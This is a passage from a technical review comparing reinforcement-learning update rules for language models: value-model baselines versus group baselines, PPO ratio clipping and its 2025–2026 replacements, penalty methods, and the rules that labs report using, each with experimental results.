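| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen, 32B (GRPO) | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The scores are practically equal. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the difference is about a third of a problem. Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but the two projects used different data and settings, and a step can contain any number of responses. Each of their steps contained 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 in total.

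The result is also weak evidence for the full PPO algorithm. The policy took a single gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect, and with $\lambda = 1$ the update was the plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Hu and colleagues already sampled 64 responses to every prompt, so they could have used the average reward of those responses as the baseline without generating more text.

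Smaller experiments give conflicting evidence about the best $\lambda$. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes Logic-RL, a project on logic puzzles in which PPO with $\lambda = 1$ clearly beat GRPO, but notes that this may not carry over to math or code. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 was stable when trained on only eight math problems. In a run with $\lambda = 1$ on four very hard problems, the computed returns grew exponentially after about 100 steps. With $\lambda = 1$ a return is just a sum of rewards, so the setting alone probably doesn't explain this growth. Training on so few problems is unusual in any case.

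### Best Practice Critic Optimization

The most direct test of a value model against a group baseline comes from Qi and colleagues, who published Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) in August 2026. They began by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, but with ordinary PPO the reward rose and then collapsed, even with $\lambda = 1$. Replacing ratio clipping with a limit on the change in the sampled token's probability, as Divergence PPO does, made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again, and they used this harder setting to find out what was wrong with the value model. They made four changes:

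- **Bounded predictions.** If every reward is 0 or 1, no expected reward can be outside that range, but an ordinary output layer can predict one. BPCO passes the output through an arctangent function that keeps it inside.
- **The final reward as the target.** The value model learns from the reward itself, as with $\lambda = 1$, even when the policy uses a lower $\lambda$. With the usual target, the value model had appeared to be very accurate, because it was partly predicting its own earlier predictions.
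- **No advantage normalisation.** As the policy approaches full reward, its advantages should shrink toward zero. Dividing them by their standard deviation enlarges what is left, which is mostly noise.
- **A length-dependent λ.** BPCO uses the formula in the last column of the table above. On the small problem set, this learned faster than $\lambda = 1$, and its accuracy on new problems held up better than with a fixed 0.99.

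The advice on normalisation contradicts the results of Xu and colleagues, whose PPO got worse on programming problems without normalisation. They gave a reward of 10 for a correct program, so their raw advantages could be ten times as large as in BPCO's tests, which may explain why the results differ.

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO. BPCO sampled one response per prompt, while Dr. GRPO sampled 16 per prompt on fewer prompts, so both used the same number of responses. Both used Divergence PPO's limit, so they differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

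| Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 math problems, responses up to 24,000 tokens | BPCO better in training and on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 17,000 math problems, up to 12,000 tokens | BPCO better on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | the same | about equal |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | open-ended prompts, graded by a language model | BPCO faster, Dr. GRPO eventually caught up |

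A third method used separate $\lambda$ values and a length-dependent $\lambda$, but not the bounded predictions or the unnormalised advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps. The details of a value model's training can therefore determine whether it beats a group average, which may explain why earlier comparisons gave conflicting results.

Developers discard the value model after training, so its input can also include information that the policy must not have. When Qi and colleagues gave it the correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster and scored higher on AIME 2025 after training on the large problem set. On the small set, including the answers led to earlier overfitting. Giving the value model the grading criteria for open-ended prompts brought no benefit.

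### Memory or extra responses

Comparing methods at the same number of responses leaves out the extra memory and computation that BPCO's value model needs, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. In the math runs with a four-billion-parameter model described earlier, updating the value model took about a quarter of the time in each training step. With GRPO, a developer could use that time to generate more responses.

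Group methods waste responses on prompts that are too easy or too hard. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all four responses in a group fail 66% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from them. With 16 responses this falls to 19%, but each prompt then needs four times as many responses. With a value model, the policy can learn from a single response per prompt, so the same number of responses covers more prompts.

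This matters little when responses are short and take little compute to generate, as in preference training, where RLOO did well, but it matters more when one attempt at a task takes hours of work with software tools. Qi and colleagues cite a 2026 method, SAO, that trains such agents with a value model and one attempt per prompt. Their own experiments cover only math and graded open-ended prompts, so they don't show how well BPCO's value model would predict success on tasks of that length.

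## Does ratio clipping suit language models?

Most of these methods keep PPO's clipping formula, however they estimate advantages. Clipping can stabilise language-model training, but it restricts rare tokens much more tightly than common ones. Several replacements from 2025 and 2026 made learning faster or more stable in their developers' tests. The test results conflict on what is wrong with clipping, and the labs that describe their training use at least four different update rules.

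### When ratios differ from 1

Clipping can affect training only once probability ratios have moved away from 1. Taking several gradient steps on each batch moves them, as does training asynchronously on responses from earlier versions of the policy.

Another cause is specific to large language models, whose developers usually generate text with one engine and train with another. They optimise the generation engine for speed, so its arithmetic differs slightly from the training engine's, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. The old policy therefore has two versions: the sampling policy, made up of the generation engine's probabilities, and the recomputed policy, made up of the training engine's probabilities for the same weights.

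The mismatch tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can send a token through different subnetworks in the two engines. Some developers therefore record the route each token takes during generation and repeat it in training, a technique called router replay. Other parts of a model can also cause a mismatch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by MiniMax on its 456-billion-parameter model, describes a difference in numerical precision that kept the reward from rising until the developers corrected it.

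Clipping has no effect if a run takes one gradient step on each fresh batch and the generation and training engines compute the same probabilities. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that whether clipping has an effect can depend on the software. The training library TRL can reuse a batch but does not split it into minibatches, while the library verl can do both. The same recipe may therefore involve clipping in verl but not in TRL.

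### Judging the policy by one token

Because the average of $|r_t - 1|$ is twice the total variation, PPO's test on each sampled token relies on a one-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the group behind BPCO, argues that this estimate is too noisy for a large vocabulary in which most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. It gives two examples:

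| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO drops the rare token from the update if its advantage is positive, even though its probability has barely changed in absolute terms. PPO keeps the common token, whose probability has changed by 19 times as much. If the rare token gains its probability evenly from all the others, $|r_t - 1|$ has an average of about 0.02 but a standard deviation of about 1, so a single sample gives a very noisy estimate of the total variation.

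Low-probability tokens are common in long responses. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model, had a probability of 0.01 or less.

Qi and colleagues tested whether restricting unlikely tokens slows learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and it learned considerably faster when they removed the clipping limits only for tokens whose probability was below 0.1. They also list the tokens that clipping drops most often, which include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", but also "the". They counted occurrences rather than rates, so the list doesn't show that clipping disproportionately drops the words that matter for reasoning.

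### DAPO: a higher upper bound

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that ordinary clipping made a model's responses to the same prompt nearly identical as training went on. With an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. DAPO raises the upper bound to 1.28 but keeps the lower bound at 0.8, because its developers feared that loosening the lower bound would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

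The two bounds have opposite effects on the variety of responses, as the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. The upper bound stops the policy from raising the probability of unlikely tokens further, while the lower bound stops it from reducing that probability further. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the upper bound has the larger effect when the range is symmetric, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

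The complete DAPO recipe raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B from 30 with plain GRPO to 50, but the higher bound contributed only 2 of those 20 points. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit contributed 6, and replacing prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect contributed 8. The test has 30 problems, so 2 points is little more than half a problem. The evidence that the higher bound preserves entropy is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

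Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that the change is too small to help rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, while a token with probability 0.8 can reach 1 instead of 0.96.

### CISPO: capped weights

MiniMax's developers found DAPO's higher clipping bound less effective in their setup, which took 16 rounds of updates on each batch. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the base model gave them low probabilities. These words' ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the later updates.

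Their alternative, clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization (CISPO), limits a token's weight without dropping its gradient:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min(r_t,\, c)\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

If the cap $c$ is 3, a good token with a ratio of 5 has a weight of 3. Its weight would be 5 without the cap and zero under PPO-Clip. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes capping the weight as accepting some bias in return for less noise.

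CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score on Qwen2.5-32B in half as many training steps. However, CISPO has no trust region, since a token whose probability has already moved a long way still has a gradient pushing it further. V-trace, which also caps the ratio, was among the worst methods in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments.

### GSPO: one ratio per response

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), also from 2025, uses a single ratio for the whole response. *HISPO* (2026) gives it as the geometric mean of the token ratios,

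$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. GSPO puts $s$ in the clipped objective in place of the token ratios. Every token in the response then has the same weight, and clipping drops either the whole response or none of it.

One extreme token has little influence on this ratio. In a response of 1,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, then $s = 1.005$. But if every token has a ratio of 1.01, the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely while $s$ is only 1.01, so the clip range has to be much narrower than PPO's.

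*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) says GSPO's updates are more stable than GRPO's, but objects that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can slow learning and that sharing one ratio across a response hides differences between tokens. The second objection matters less when the advantages come from GRPO, which already gives every token in a response the same advantage.

GSPO probably works because of which responses its clipping drops rather than how it weights the rest. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems with GSPO's clipping, both with and without weighting responses by the ratio. The two learning curves mostly overlapped.

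### Divergence PPO: a limit on probability moved

Qi and colleagues' own solution, Divergence PPO, keeps PPO's mask but replaces the test on the ratio. It drops a sample when two conditions hold:

- the update has already moved the token in the direction that its advantage favours;
- the estimated divergence between the old and new policies exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

Computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest estimate treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else:

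$$D_t = \left|\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right|.$$

This estimate never exceeds the true total variation. A more detailed estimate also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, but it performed about the same. Another version uses the KL divergence between the two options.

Yao and colleagues point out that the total-variation rule amounts to clipping the ratio at $1 \pm \delta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. With $\delta = 0.15$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.16 before it loses its gradient, compared with 0.012 under PPO. A token with probability 0.8 can move between 0.65 and 0.95, almost the same range as under PPO.

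The paper supports its rule with versions of the policy improvement bound for undiscounted responses. The version it recommends for long responses subtracts an error term equal to four times the maximum reward times the summed total variation. The surrogate's gain is at most half this error term, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement. The choice of threshold therefore rests on experiments, as it does in PPO.

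### Collapse on solvable problems

The group first tested Divergence PPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 solvable math problems that it later used for BPCO. Each batch had 512 responses and was used for four gradient steps.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio-weighted gradient without any limit | collapse |
| CISPO with a cap of 3 | collapse |
| PPO's mask, measured from the recomputed policy | collapse |
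| Divergence PPO | nearly full reward |

In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the two engines grew during training, while Divergence PPO kept it small. The learning rates were very low, so small steps alone did not prevent the collapse.

To find the cause of the collapse, Qi and colleagues went back to the version without any limit and added the weakest mask that would stabilise it. Training stabilised when they dropped only tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that penalising a token the model considers likely may damage what it already knows.

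Because the experiment changed only the mask, the result is good evidence that a few large updates caused the collapse, at least in this model. It is not evidence against ratio clipping. A token whose probability falls by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO's usual lower bound of 0.8 would also drop it, provided the ratio is computed relative to the sampling policy.

### Results on AIME and human preferences

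The larger experiments used about 13,000 math problems and five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. In all five, Divergence PPO learned faster and finished with better AIME 2024 and 2025 scores than GRPO with a higher upper clipping bound. CISPO was generally less stable. It collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter base model without router replay, while GRPO collapsed on the version of that model already trained to reason. On the base model, Divergence PPO without router replay outperformed the other two methods even when they used it.

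The settings cast doubt on part of the paper's explanation. The total-variation version used a threshold of 0.2 in four of the five configurations. GRPO's lower bound drops a bad token once it has lost a fifth of its probability, an absolute change of at most 0.2. Divergence PPO was therefore at least as permissive as GRPO for every bad token and nearly all good ones. Even the paper's example of a dangerous change, from 0.99 to 0.80, is within the threshold. The improvement in these runs most likely came from giving rare tokens more freedom, not from restraining common ones.

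Divergence PPO also did well with a learned reward model. In 150 steps, a four-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. Later checkpoints earned more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval, a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward model, so training still has to stop at the right time.

### Disputed details

Researchers disagree about whether to measure change from the sampling policy or the recomputed policy. Suppose the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.6, the training engine gives it 0.5 with the same weights, and an update lowers this to 0.45. The ratio to the recomputed policy is 0.9, within the usual clip range, but the ratio to the sampling policy is 0.75, outside that range. Many open-source implementations use the recomputed policy, as do Zheng, Lin and colleagues in their 2025 work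 on stabilising training.

Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues switched a stable version of Divergence PPO from the sampling policy to the recomputed policy. They had deliberately used a low-precision number format that worsens the mismatch between the sampling and training engines, so the choice of policy may matter less when the engines agree more closely. They also estimate that using the sampling policy reduces training computation by about 25%, because it avoids an extra calculation.

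Qi and colleagues also dispute the value of capped weights. In their small test, a cap of 3 made training collapse earlier, perhaps because it mostly weakens the gradients of rare tokens. However, MiniMax had good results with capped weights, and Qi and colleagues capped the weights of all methods at 5 in their large experiments. Some cap seems sensible with Divergence PPO, because its limits allow a rare token's ratio to reach the hundreds.

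As for which bound to loosen, DAPO's developers chose the upper one. Qi and colleagues tried each option on tokens with a probability below 0.1:

| Limit removed | Learning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | little faster | stayed high |
| Lower | much faster at first, then reward fell | collapsed |
| Both | fast and stable | no collapse |

This pattern fits the two bounds' opposite effects on entropy. It also supports DAPO's caution about the lower bound, but only when the upper bound stays in place.

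### Other ways to set the clip range

Two other proposals from 2026 also let the clip range depend on a token's old probability. For small changes, a token contributes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{\text{old}}(r_t - 1)^2$ to the KL divergence. Cai and colleagues give every token the same budget, which leads to the limit

$$|r_t - 1| \le \sqrt{\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

One method is called Riemannian isometric policy optimization (RIPO). BandPO instead computes how far one token's probability could move while the whole distribution stays within a chosen divergence. The probability moves furthest when all the other tokens' probabilities are scaled by the same factor, so finding the limit only requires solving an equation with one unknown.

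The table shows how far a good token's probability can rise, or a bad one's can fall, before the token loses its gradient. The BandPO figures are for a limit of 0.1 on KL(old, new), and the RIPO figures are for $\delta = 0.02$.

| Rule | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| DAPO | 0.008 to 0.013 | 0.64 to 1 |
| RIPO | 0 to 0.024 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
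| BandPO | almost 0 to 0.13 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Divergence PPO, δ = 0.15 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.65 to 0.95 |

The rules barely differ for the common token, but their upper limits for the rare token differ more than tenfold. Cai and colleagues report AIME 2024 scores up to 60% higher, in relative terms, than GRPO's. In tests on models with three to eight billion parameters, BandPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO's higher bound on math benchmarks.

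*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a token's own ratio doesn't reflect how much more or less likely the text before it has become. EPIC therefore limits the product of all the ratios up to that token and uses their geometric mean as the weight. The allowed range for the product widens along the response. At the 100th token, if the old policy gave the tokens so far an average probability of 0.5, the product can range from about 0.62 to 2.18.

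They compared several rules on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch and three runs per method. The scores are averages over four competition-math benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| GSPO | 32.8% |
| RIPO | 33.0% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

RIPO did worse than DAPO here, even though four of its developers also worked on EPIC. The other methods used their published clip settings, which may not suit this task. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks. In a separate comparison, adding router replay to GRPO with a higher upper bound raised its average from 34.0% to between 36.4% and 36.8%, while EPIC scored 38.1% without router replay. Reducing the mismatch between engines can therefore help about as much as some changes to the clipping rule.

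### A return to penalties

Three of the 2026 proposals replace the hard cutoff with a penalty or with the solution to a penalised objective. In Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO), Çağatan and colleagues apply SPO, Xie and colleagues' quadratic penalty on the ratio, to language models. They trained 80 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math. GRPO became unstable at about eight passes over each batch and collapsed at 16 in most configurations. CFPO stayed stable longer and reached similar accuracy, though its reward rose more slowly at first.

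They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model, using RLOO's advantages with either clipping or the penalty:

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 59.6 |
| Clipping | 7.3 | 18.2 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| CFPO | 11.3 | 17.1 | 20.1 | 55.6 |

CFPO and clipping performed similarly on Arena-Hard and unadjusted AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. CFPO relied less on long answers and preserved more of the model's ability to follow precise instructions, as measured by IFEval. But its penalty weakens the gradient even inside the clip range, so some of the benefit may come from smaller updates. A lower learning rate might have helped clipping in the same way.

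Yao and colleagues found that a penalty on the ratio can fail badly. In their experiments, both SPO and GRPO often collapsed when the model ran with eight-bit numbers, which increase the mismatch between engines. Their divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO) penalises the change in probability instead. Each token contributes

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}\,(r_t - 1)^2.$$

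The extra factor $\pi_{\text{old}}$ makes a large difference for rare tokens. If a good token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, SPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ multiplies its gradient by −494, while DRPO with $\delta = 0.15$ multiplies it by 0.93. This may explain why CFPO did well on smaller models without mixture-of-experts layers, where the mismatch was probably less severe.

DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method in all six of Yao and colleagues' settings. Training without a trust region worked in three of them, but performance fell in the other three. In one of these, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model dropped from 25% to 17%. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse than DRPO. Dropping the factor $|A_t|$ from the penalty made training unstable, because the size of the permitted change then depended on the size of the advantage.

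Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO, but a probability can't change by more than 1. Taken literally, this threshold would multiply every gradient by between 0.92 and 1.08 and never push a token's probability back toward its old value. The number is probably a coefficient on a different scale, but if it isn't, the penalty was too weak to explain the results.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) returns to the KL(new, old) penalty. Its method calculates the best policy under that penalty and trains the model to match it, much like the algorithm that Liu, Cai and colleagues analysed in 2019. The method was more stable than PPO on math, reading comprehension and instruction following. But in the main experiments, a model trained with DPO supplied an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, so the gains may not come from the update rule alone.

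### What labs report using

Developers of large models report using different update rules. The table draws on MiniMax's own report and on summaries by Li, Wu and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues.

| Update rule | Models |
|---|---|
| Token-level clipping with GRPO | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 |
| Response-level clipping with GSPO | Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld, Harvey Tenet |
| Capped weights with CISPO | MiniMax-M1 |
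| Policy mirror descent | Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2.5 |

The theory of PPO-Penalty, the less popular variant of PPO, is based on mirror descent, so a related method is in use at scale. The labs' choices don't show which rule is best, because labs also differ in their data, software and ways of reducing the mismatch between training and inference engines.

The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their update rules. *DAPO* stated in 2025 that OpenAI concealed key details of the training when it announced its o1 reasoning model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the best closed models are still trained with ratio clipping.
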